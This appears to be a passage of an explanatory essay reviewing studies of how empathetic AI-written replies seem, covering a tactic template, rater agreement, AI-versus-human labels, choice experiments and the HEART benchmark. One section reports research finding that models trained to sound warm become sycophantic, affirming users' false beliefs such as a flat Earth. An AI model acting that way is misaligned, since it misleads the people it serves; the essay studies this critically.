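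Reply length doesn't explain the models' lead over the human writers, though it may explain chatbots' lead over clinicians. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded its length limit and averaged 234 words, the same as the human writers. Llama (147 words) and Qwen (166) wrote less than people did and still scored higher.

### Ten tactics and one coded reply

The researchers split the replies into phrases and labeled each phrase as one of ten "tactics". The examples here are replies Ana might get after losing her job.

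| Tactic | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | Expresses their own reaction | "I'm so sorry" |
| Validation (V) | Treats the other person's feelings as normal or justified | "That makes sense" |
| Paraphrasing (P) | Restates or interprets the person's situation or feelings | "You've just lost your job" |
| Empowerment (E) | Praises or encourages | "You've got this" |
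| Advice (A) | Suggests something to do | "Try updating your CV" |
| Information (I) | States a relevant fact or points to a resource | "Most people find work within a year" |
| Reappraisal (R) | Offers another way to see the situation | "This is temporary" |
| Self-disclosure | Mentions a similar experience | "I lost my job last year" |
| Assistance | Offers to help personally | "I can read your application" |
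| Questioning | Asks about the situation or feelings | "What happened?" |

Suppose a model writes to Ana: "I'm so sorry you lost your job. It's understandable that you feel scared. You've got this. You could update your CV this week, because small tasks help people feel in control. This won't last forever." A coder would split it like this:

| Phrase | Tactic |
|---|---|
| I'm so sorry | X |
| you lost your job. | P |
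| It's understandable that | V |
| you feel scared. | P |
| You've got this. | E |
| You could update your CV this week, | A |
| because small tasks help people feel in control. | I |
| This won't last forever. | R |

The reply to Ana becomes the sequence XPVPEAIR, all of which fits the template that the researchers found. The template starts with an optional X, followed by any mixture of P and V. An optional X or E comes next, then any mixture of A, I and P, then any mixture of V, X, E and R. Longer replies keep alternating between the last two mixtures.

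The reply is also wrong to say "You feel scared", since Ana was mostly relieved. The phrase still counts as paraphrasing because coders label what a phrase does, not whether it is true. The blunter friend who wrote "You hated that place, I bet you slept well" was right about her, but a coder would probably mark that whole reply as a single stretch of paraphrasing, which is too short to fit the template.

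### How often replies follow the template

The researchers built the template from the replies to the 101 posts, then tested it on a second set of 1,000 posts with newer models. For the human replies in the second set, they used each post's top-voted comment of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the tactics this time, and its labels matched the human coders' less well for validation and reappraisal than for most other tactics.

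| Writer | Replies that fit the template (%) | Share of a fitting reply that the template covers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with a psychology background | 40.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Reddit users (second set) | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o (second set) | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (second set) | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 32B (second set) | 59.9 | 81.1 |

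In the first set, people used about as many different tactics per reply as the models, between five and six, but people's replies varied more from one to the next. Reddit users mentioned their own experience in 68% of their comments and the psychology group did so in 17% of their replies, while the models in the first set never did.

The template allows any of seven tactics, in a fairly free order, after a reply has acknowledged the person's situation or feelings. A reply fits mainly if it opens with that acknowledgement and then avoids asking questions, offering personal help or telling a similar story. Most Reddit comments failed at the start, since only 12% fitted even the shortest version of the template, which covers little more than the opening.

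The paper also compares each model with a group of 27 people, whose replies will vary more than a single writer's. It doesn't report how much each person's own replies varied. But models from three developers fitted the same template, so the pattern isn't specific to one model. Of the six models, Qwen2.5 fitted the template most often and Qwen3, the newest, least often, so later models may depart from it further.

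### Whether the template explains the ratings

The paper suggests that models get high ratings because they use a template people like, but it doesn't compare the ratings of replies that fit the template with those of replies that don't. Its figures do show how large the effect would have to be. On average, 86% of the models' replies in the first set fitted, compared with 40% of the human ones, and the models' average rating was 4.17. If the template were the whole explanation, the advantage d of a fitting reply would have to satisfy

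4.17 − 3.71 = (0.86 − 0.40) × d,

so d would be about one point on the five-point scale. Human replies that fit the template would then average about 4.3 and the others about 3.3. The researchers could check this with ratings they already have, since about 117 of the 290 human replies fitted. A full point would be a large effect for the choice and order of tactics, so the template probably explains only part of the models' lead. The rest could come from how well each phrase suits the post, or from something as simple as more careful writing.

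According to the template study, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) identified short phrases that predicted how empathetic a reply seemed. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that GPT-4's lead in compassion ratings came partly from replies that conveyed more understanding, validation and care. But raters who like a reply tend to score it highly on everything, as Hatch and colleagues' participants did.

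### How well people and models judge the wording

Ratings can show which wording works only if raters agree about what they are rating. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, three models and a group of crowdworkers judge 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The judges answered 21 questions from four sets, some existing and some new, and the researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

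The experts agreed well about visible features of the text, but less well about whether a reply showed understanding. Their median kappa was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.69 on whether it encouraged the other person to say more. It was 0.43 on whether the supporter demonstrated understanding by paraphrasing, and 0.29 on the similar question of whether the reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings. Even from experts, a high empathy rating is therefore better evidence that a reply contains certain visible features than that it shows understanding.

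Across all the questions, the experts' median agreement with each other was 0.58, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with them was 0.60. These figures don't quite show that Gemini judges as well as an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with one other expert but Gemini with the median of all three. Using the median tends to raise agreement, as averaging the readers' ratings did for GPT-4.

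The crowdworkers were less reliable than the models. They agreed with experts only slightly more on questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between these two kinds of agreement was 0.17 for crowdworkers, compared with 0.67 for Gemini. Most ratings of chatbots' replies outside medicine come from people recruited in a similar way. Their ratings are the right measure of what ordinary readers like, but a poor guide to which replies an expert would call good support.

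### People can learn the wording too

Some of the same researchers then tested whether practice could improve people's wording. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026) reports an experiment with 968 people in the United States. Each had three four-minute text conversations with a language model that played someone in trouble, such as after losing a job or the death of a relative. Between conversations, one group got personal feedback from a model acting as a coach, and another watched two videos of less than a minute each. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

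Another model scored the conversations on six behaviours. Three counted in a person's favour: encouraging the partner to say more, validating their emotions and showing understanding. The other three counted against the person: giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions.

| | No training | Videos | Coach | Coach and videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who reliably improved (%) | 2.9 | 9.0 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
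| People who reliably got worse (%) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Coaching improved all six behaviours. It raised encouragement to say more by 0.59 standard deviations and lowered unsolicited advice by 0.57. The videos, however, reduced unsolicited advice just as much. Most people in every group showed no reliable change, which is unsurprising after only a few minutes of practice.

The coaching model and the scoring model used the same principles, so people could have learned to raise their scores without seeming more empathetic to other people. To check, Kumar and colleagues asked other people to choose the more empathetic of two conversations, and their choices agreed with the scores. The experiment is better evidence than the template study that wording affects perceived empathy, because the researchers changed people's wording by random assignment. They report that coaching didn't make the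 participants' replies more alike, so a writer can apparently earn better ratings without adopting a template.

People's ratings of their own empathy were unrelated to how well they expressed it. Many reported feeling empathy for their partner but didn't put it into words. So even in people, how skilfully someone expresses empathy is weak evidence of whether they feel it.

The behaviours rewarded in this experiment differ somewhat from those in the template. In the first set of template replies, the models gave advice 89% to 99% of the time and asked a question at most 11% of the time, so Kumar and colleagues' scorer might have marked many of them down. The setting may explain the difference, since people who post on Reddit often ask for advice, and a model has less reason to ask a question when the researchers have requested only one reply. Still, the difference means that no single set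 of behaviours accounts for what people find empathetic.

### Averages and placebos

To explain the quality of the models' wording, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares it to the wisdom of the crowd in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), published in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. In 1906, Francis Galton found that hundreds of visitors to a livestock fair guessed an animal's weight very differently, but their average was close to the truth because their errors cancelled out. The errors of Ana's five observers partly cancelled out in the same way.

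In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Thornton argues that training a model on the writing of millions of people "wears off the sharp edges" of individual replies. One friend may reply by changing the subject, another by lecturing and a third by making a bad joke. These lapses differ from person to person, while phrases like "I'm so sorry" recur, so text based on what people typically write contains more such phrases and fewer lapses. On this account, a model can write better than most individuals without any special insight into the person it is replying to.

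The template study gives this idea some support. The tactics the psychology group used most were also those the models used most, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But the models don't simply reproduce what people typically write. If they did, their replies to Reddit posts would often include a personal story. Developers have good reason to discourage chatbots from inventing such stories, and training on raters' preferences favours what raters like over what is typical. Comparing models before and after that training would show how much averaging alone contributes.

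Averaging also removes only those errors that differ from writer to writer, not the ones most writers share. If nearly everyone assumes that losing a job is frightening, the replies of a model trained on their writing will reflect the same assumption about Ana.

Thornton also compares empathic AI to placebos. A sugar pill can make patients feel better, but that doesn't settle whether a doctor should prescribe one. Similarly, he suggests, even clear benefits may not justify using empathic AI.

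How empathetic a reply seems also depends on who people think wrote it. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* tested this in nine studies with 6,282 people, by labelling the same AI-written replies as either human or AI. People found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, mainly when the replies emphasised shared emotion and care. The wording seems to matter too, since telling people who wrote each reply reduced GPT-4's lead in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments but didn't remove it.

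### Training models to sound warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) changed models' style and measured their factual accuracy to test whether a pleasing style and correct content always come together. If they did, a high rating for one would be some guarantee of the other. "Sycophancy" in the title means agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.

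The researchers took chatbot replies from real conversations with people and had them rewritten to sound warmer, with more validation and closeness but the same content. The training set contained 3,667 pairs of messages, according to a 2025 version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on the new replies, then asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

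| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

On plain questions, the average increase in error rate ranged from 4.9 points for trivia to 8.6 for medicine. These averages are well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. Even the smaller increases matter, since the original models' error rates on these tasks were only 4% to 35%.

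The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for a drop by the smallest model on one test, so they hadn't become less capable in general. Further training by itself wasn't the cause of their errors either. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The researchers suggest that warm language in human writing tends to go with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns to write warmly also learns to avoid contradicting people.

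Changing only the tone of the training replies made the models warmer and their claims less accurate, so a warm tone is no sign that the content is right.

The study measured accuracy about facts, and warmth training might not reduce accuracy about feelings in the same way. People usually know their own feelings best, so a model that agrees with someone who writes "I think I'm relieved" will usually be right, unlike one that agrees with "I think the Earth is flat." Warmth training would be more likely to reduce accuracy when a person's words hide the feeling, as "I'm fine" can. Testing the original and warm models on stories whose authors had rated their own emotions would show whether the training affects accuracy about feelings too.

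### Choosing when to use a template

Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm reply opens with sympathy, then adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" In the template study's scheme, this would probably count as emotional expression, paraphrasing, validation and more paraphrasing, which exactly matches the shortest version of the template.

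That is no reason to reject templates. Counselling courses teach people to acknowledge, reflect and reassure, and we don't conclude that counsellors who do this understand nothing. Someone who learned the template and filled it in carefully might become a better friend. The template study also points out that the models' replies, unlike a recorded message, usually referred to what the person had written. To paraphrase a long post about a divorce, a model has to select what matters in it.

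Using the template well also means recognising when it doesn't fit. Kumar and colleagues note that a phrase validating someone in one context can sound patronising in another. Desmond Ong, a co-author of the template study, told the Association for Psychological Science that validating language can be very harmful in the wrong context, such as when someone is considering self-harm. The template doesn't show whether "that makes sense" will comfort a grieving person or encourage a deluded one, so its user has to judge that from the situation.

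The template study can't show how well models make this decision, because every post came from someone seeking support and the prompt asked for an empathetic reply. The results hint that models adjust what they write to suit the post. Advice appeared in 89% to 99% of their replies in the first set but in only 55% to 81% in the second, which included posts from forums where people confess or get something off their chest. But the models and the labelling method also changed between the two sets.

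In one of the study's examples, someone had written about flying into such a rage over a video game that they harmed themselves. GPT-4 Turbo replied that it was sorry, called the passion for the game understandable and the self-harm concerning, and then listed six suggestions. The list began with time limits, breathing exercises and physical activity, and ended with seeing a therapist if the anger became too much to handle alone. A better reading of the post might have led to the same suggestions with the therapist first.

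## Whether recipients feel understood, and whether they were understood

To learn whether a reply was right about someone's feelings as well as how it came across, researchers have to ask the person who wrote the message how they felt, then how the reply made them feel. They can't rely on outside raters for this.

### Two measures from the same people

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, used both measures. They asked people to record a description of a complex situation they were dealing with, and to rate from 1 to 7 how much happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust they felt about it. Either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat then read the transcript, wrote a reply and estimated the person's six ratings. The researchers asked the human writers to make the person feel understood, and matched the length of Bing Chat's replies to the median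 length of the human replies.

The original participants later came back to read one reply each. The researchers told some that Bing Chat had written it and others that a person had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Participants rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, and the average of these six ratings is the score for feeling heard. They also rated how accurately the reply captured what they had said, how well the responder understood them, and how connected they felt to the responder.

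A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Experiments and statistical analysis practice"), reruns the analysis on the researchers' public data from 455 people. These are the average scores out of 7:

| | Feeling heard | Accuracy of the reply, as judged by the recipient | Responder understood me | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat wrote the reply | 5.74 | 5.92 | 5.79 | 4.71 |
| A person wrote the reply | 5.17 | 5.24 | 5.07 | 4.07 |
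| Labelled as Bing Chat's | 5.13 | 5.44 | 5.09 | 3.94 |
| Labelled as a person's | 5.81 | 5.75 | 5.80 | 4.88 |

Bing Chat's replies made people feel 0.57 points more heard than human replies did (95% confidence interval, 0.32 to 0.83), but the AI label made them feel 0.68 points less heard (0.43 to 0.94). The label lowered scores about equally whether Bing Chat or a person had written the reply. When the labels were true, the two effects nearly cancelled out, so people felt about as heard by Bing Chat as by a person.

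Two of the main objections to the clinical comparisons don't apply here, because the recipients were judging replies to their own messages and the replies were of similar length. But the human writers had no training in emotional support, so the results don't show how Bing Chat would compare with a therapist.

### How well Bing Chat read the emotions

According to a news release from USC, the researchers' university, Bing Chat detected people's emotions better than the untrained human writers did. The data set scores each estimate by its average distance from the person's own ratings. If r is the person's rating of an emotion and e is the estimate, the error is

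E = (|r₁ − e₁| + … + |r₆ − e₆|) ÷ 6,

so lower is better.

One participant, like Ana, had lost a job. Bing Chat wrote that it must have been "a huge shock" and estimated the person's surprise at 7 and happiness at 1. The person had rated them at 4 and 3. Bing Chat's error averaged 1.33 points across all six emotions. The person rated the reply 5 for making them feel heard and 4.5 for accuracy.

Bing Chat could have done well at this task mostly by knowing how people with a problem usually feel. The course prints the full data for ten people who received one of its replies, correctly labelled. Three of them were a mother who was thinking of sending her son to live with his father, someone frustrated by a cousin who wouldn't help themselves, and a man looking after his father while overwhelmed by other problems. Bing Chat gave all three the same estimates: happiness 1, sadness 6, fear 5, anger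 4, surprise 2 and disgust 3. They rated their own disgust at 3, 4 and 7.

Using those same six numbers as the estimates for all ten people would have produced an average error of 1.15 points. Bing Chat's estimates had an average error of 1.03, and its advantage came mainly from two people whose feelings were far from the usual pattern. Ten people are too few to show how much of its accuracy in the whole sample came from guessing typical feelings. Running the same comparison on all the public data would show this, and whether the human writers did any better than the fixed estimates.

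### Whether accuracy explained feeling heard

Accuracy can't explain the effect of the label. The researchers chose the label independently of the reply, so replies labelled as Bing Chat's were, on average, as accurate as those labelled as a person's.

Accuracy in reading emotions could explain some of the effect of who wrote the reply, but Bing Chat also offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions than people did. People more often described their own experiences. If Bing Chat read emotions better and also wrote more supportive replies, comparing its replies with people's can't show which difference made recipients feel heard.

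A more direct check compares the error in the estimates of each person's emotions with how heard that person felt. Among the ten people above, the correlation was −0.37, in the expected direction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.81 to 0.34. Bing Chat's error was 1.33 for three of the ten. One was the person who had lost a job, and the other two gave the highest possible score for feeling heard.

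Even a clear correlation in the full data would be hard to interpret. When someone describes their feelings in detail, those feelings are easier to estimate and the writer has more to respond to. The estimates were also separate from the replies, so a writer could estimate someone's fear correctly and never mention it. To measure the accuracy of a reply, researchers would have to list the feelings it attributes to the person and compare them with the person's ratings.

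Recipients' own judgements of accuracy can't replace this measure, because the AI label lowered them by 0.32 points (0.05 to 0.58) for the same replies. One of the questions behind those judgements was also whether the reply accurately summarised what the person had said, and a reply to Ana could accurately repeat "I'm fine" but miss her relief.

### The same words from a person or a machine

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, reports a similar label effect across several language models, short and long replies, and different delays before the reply arrived. This makes it less likely that the AI label lowered scores because participants disliked Bing Chat in particular or doubted what it could do in 2023.

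Rubin and colleagues also found that participants who suspected a person of using AI to write a reply found the reply less empathetic and supportive. This is weaker evidence than the effect of the labels because the researchers didn't control who became suspicious. Some participants might have suspected AI because they found a reply generic or cold.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a separate experiment in which researchers assigned labels saying that medical advice came from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Participants rated advice labeled as human 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic than advice labeled as AI, and 0.26 more than advice labeled as coming from a human working with an AI. Mentioning a human alongside the AI therefore did little to raise empathy ratings. The labels didn't affect how easy participants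 found the advice to understand, so the AI labels didn't lower every rating.

When researchers randomly assign the labels to identical replies, any difference in how heard readers feel must come from what they believe about the author. A score for feeling heard therefore depends partly on those beliefs, not only on how well the reply describes the reader's feelings.

Readers needn't be prejudiced to react this way. "I can understand why you feel torn" is a claim about the writer as well as the reader. When Ben writes it to Ana, he is telling her that he has thought about her situation and perhaps recognises it from his own life. A reader who believes that a chatbot can't do either has a reason to give the sentence less weight when a chatbot writes it. This would explain why, in the studies by Rubin and colleagues, the label mattered mainly for replies about shared emotion and care, which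 make the most claims about the writer. It also fits the results of Yin's study, where the AI label lowered ratings of connection by 0.93 points and ratings of accuracy by only 0.32.

### Choosing a person and preferring the AI's reply

In most of these experiments, researchers decided whose reply each participant would read. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose. Each participant read about a situation, imagined being in it, and picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were true, and the AI replies in the first two studies came from GPT-4o. In the fourth study, participants instead described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should reply to each. The researchers obtained real replies to up to two of the six.

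The table shows how often people chose a human reply and how much higher they rated the AI's replies on a seven-point scale. The first study combined all the ratings into one score.

| Study | Participants | Situations | Human writers | Chose a human (%) | AI's lead in empathy | AI's lead in feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.1 | 0.89 (combined) | 0.89 (combined) |
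| 2 | 196 | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.8 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Imagined | Selected volunteers and crisis responders | 62.1 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 | Participants' own | People recruited online | 58.4 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

On average, participants modestly preferred human replies, but in the first and fourth studies about a quarter chose the AI most of the time. Some participants may have tried both decks out of curiosity, which would pull the averages towards 50% and hide a stronger preference.

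The two results are compatible, although Wenger and colleagues call the pattern a paradox. People chose based on what they expected or wanted, before they saw the reply, and then rated what they read. Lack of experience with the AI's replies probably doesn't explain the whole preference for humans, because participants in the first three studies saw a reply after each of 16 or 20 choices and still chose a human more often overall.

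Recipients may have wanted something that the main ratings didn't measure. The AI's replies did not reliably feel more authentic than high-quality human replies, or make people feel more connected to the responder. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people sometimes prefer a human reply even if they have to wait for it.

One proposed reason people value human empathy is that it takes effort, which shows the recipient that they matter. Participants gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, but in all four studies they thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones. Either they took a careful, detailed reply as a sign of effort even when they knew a machine had written it, or they answered as if the AI were a person.

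The method could also have exaggerated the AI's lead, because participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen. If they chose the AI for problems that are easier to answer well, its replies would have had an advantage unrelated to the writing. In the fourth study, the comparison also relied on the 119 people who had chosen each source at least once, which left out those with the strongest preferences.

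Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the replies, and found no clear difference when the labels were true. Their confidence interval still includes an AI lead of up to about 0.3 points, so their result is compatible with the lead of 0.26 in Wenger's fourth study. GPT-4o may also write better replies than Bing Chat did.

Wenger and colleagues found that people can feel more heard by a source they would rather not choose. The researchers didn't measure whether the replies were right about people's feelings, so the results don't show that the source understood them.

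### A conversation that stops after one reply

A wrong reading does less harm if the person can correct it. Ana can tell Ben, "I'm glad to be out of there," and he can stop reassuring her about her prospects and ask what she wants to do next. His response to the correction may matter more than his first guess in whether she feels understood.

*HEART* (2026), from researchers at the company Hippocratic AI and three universities, comes closer to testing this than studies of single messages do. It uses 300 conversations from a collection in which paid volunteers played a "seeker", who describes a problem, and a "supporter", who responds. Each conversation stops just after the seeker has said something emotionally important, such as "I feel like giving up." People and language models, including GPT-5, then wrote the supporter's next message in one to three sentences. Three people from a pool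 of 12 answered each conversation.

Raters who didn't know who had written the messages preferred the model's in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, they chose the model's messages about 57% of the time.

In 20 of the conversations, the researchers used a language model to rewrite the seeker's messages so that the seeker was angry, sceptical or resistant to help, either from the start or after a gradual or sudden change. The leading models, which had beaten the average person in the ordinary conversations, only matched the average person in these. People more often pointed out the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat reassurance and problem-solving. The seekers' hostility could plausibly have removed the models' lead, but with so few conversations, the lead could also have disappeared by chance.

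The conversations with these resistant seekers test one part of correcting a misunderstanding. If a seeker has just rejected the supporter's advice, the supporter should recognise that and change course in the next message. But each conversation ends with the message being rated, so the seeker never answers it, and a supporter could misread the seeker again and still win.

In one of the benchmark's examples of a well-attuned reply, the supporter tells a seeker stuck at home while their friends move on, "You're not lazy; you're exhausted and discouraged." This description is specific enough for the seeker to reject. If they answered, "No, I'm bored, and I'm jealous of them," the reply would look much less attuned. Raters who see only the supporter's message have to judge whether the description sounds right without knowing whether the seeker would agree.

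*HEART* acknowledges that it measures how empathetic a message sounds, not how supported anyone feels. Its ranking also calls for some caution because Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, came second among the systems tested. The finding about resistant seekers doesn't depend on where Polaris ranked.

### An experiment that separates style from accuracy

To find out whether being right about someone's feelings makes them feel understood, researchers would have to vary only what a reply says about those feelings. Yin's, Rubin's and Wenger's teams did not do this, and neither did *HEART*.

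Suppose Ana and Cara lose their jobs when their department closes. They write similar messages about it, but their private ratings of their feelings show that Ana feels relieved and Cara feels afraid. Researchers prepare two replies. One reads, "I'm so sorry about your job. It makes sense that you feel relieved." The other is identical except that it replaces "relieved" with "afraid". Both use the same tactics in the same order, so neither has an advantage from its template. The researchers then recruit many people like Ana and many like Cara, and randomly give each person one of the two replies.

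| | Reply that names relief | Reply that names fear |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt relieved | Right | Wrong |
| People who felt afraid | Wrong | Right |

If H is the average score for feeling heard in each cell, the effect of accuracy is

½ × [(H(relieved, relief) − H(relieved, fear)) + (H(afraid, fear) − H(afraid, relief))].

Any general advantage of one reply cancels out, so the researchers wouldn't need to make the two replies equally appealing, which is hard to do and even harder to prove. If the reply about fear sounds warmer and gains w points from everyone, the first difference falls by w and the second rises by w, leaving their sum unchanged.

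Such a study would need more people than Yin's. The difference between Bing Chat's replies and people's was about 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half that size, researchers would need about 16 ÷ 0.2² = 400 people who received a correct reply and 400 who received a wrong one.

A third reply that names no feeling, such as "However you feel about it makes sense," would show whether people feel more heard when a reply names the right feeling or only less heard when it names the wrong one. If they felt as heard by this reply as by the correct one, a chatbot could do well by never saying anything specific. The correct reply could also do worse than the vague one, since someone who is ashamed of feeling relieved may not want a stranger to point it out.

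The researchers should then let recipients answer, have the writer respond, and measure again how heard the recipients feel. A warm but mistaken reply might make recipients feel heard only until they correct it. Or a writer who accepts a correction might make them feel as understood as one who was right from the start. The researchers could also tell half of the recipients that an AI wrote the replies, to test whether people forgive a mistake more readily when they think a person made it.

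People may also come to agree with a reply that was wrong at first. If Ana reads that she must be frightened, she might begin to wonder whether she is. The researchers should therefore ask people to rate their feelings before reading anything, as Yin and colleagues did, and again afterwards. They should also use fairly mild events, since a deliberately mistaken reply could hurt someone in serious distress.

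Wenger and colleagues' data may already allow a rough version of this test. Before each choice in the first three studies, participants wrote three words describing how they would feel in the situation. The replies they received had been written in advance, so people who had chosen different words sometimes read the same reply. Researchers could check whether a reply made people feel more heard when it matched their own words. The feelings were imagined, though, and the comparison would be useful only for situations where people's words differed. It would be of little use for the one about arriving to visit your father and learning that he had died in his sleep, where most people probably wrote some version of "sad".
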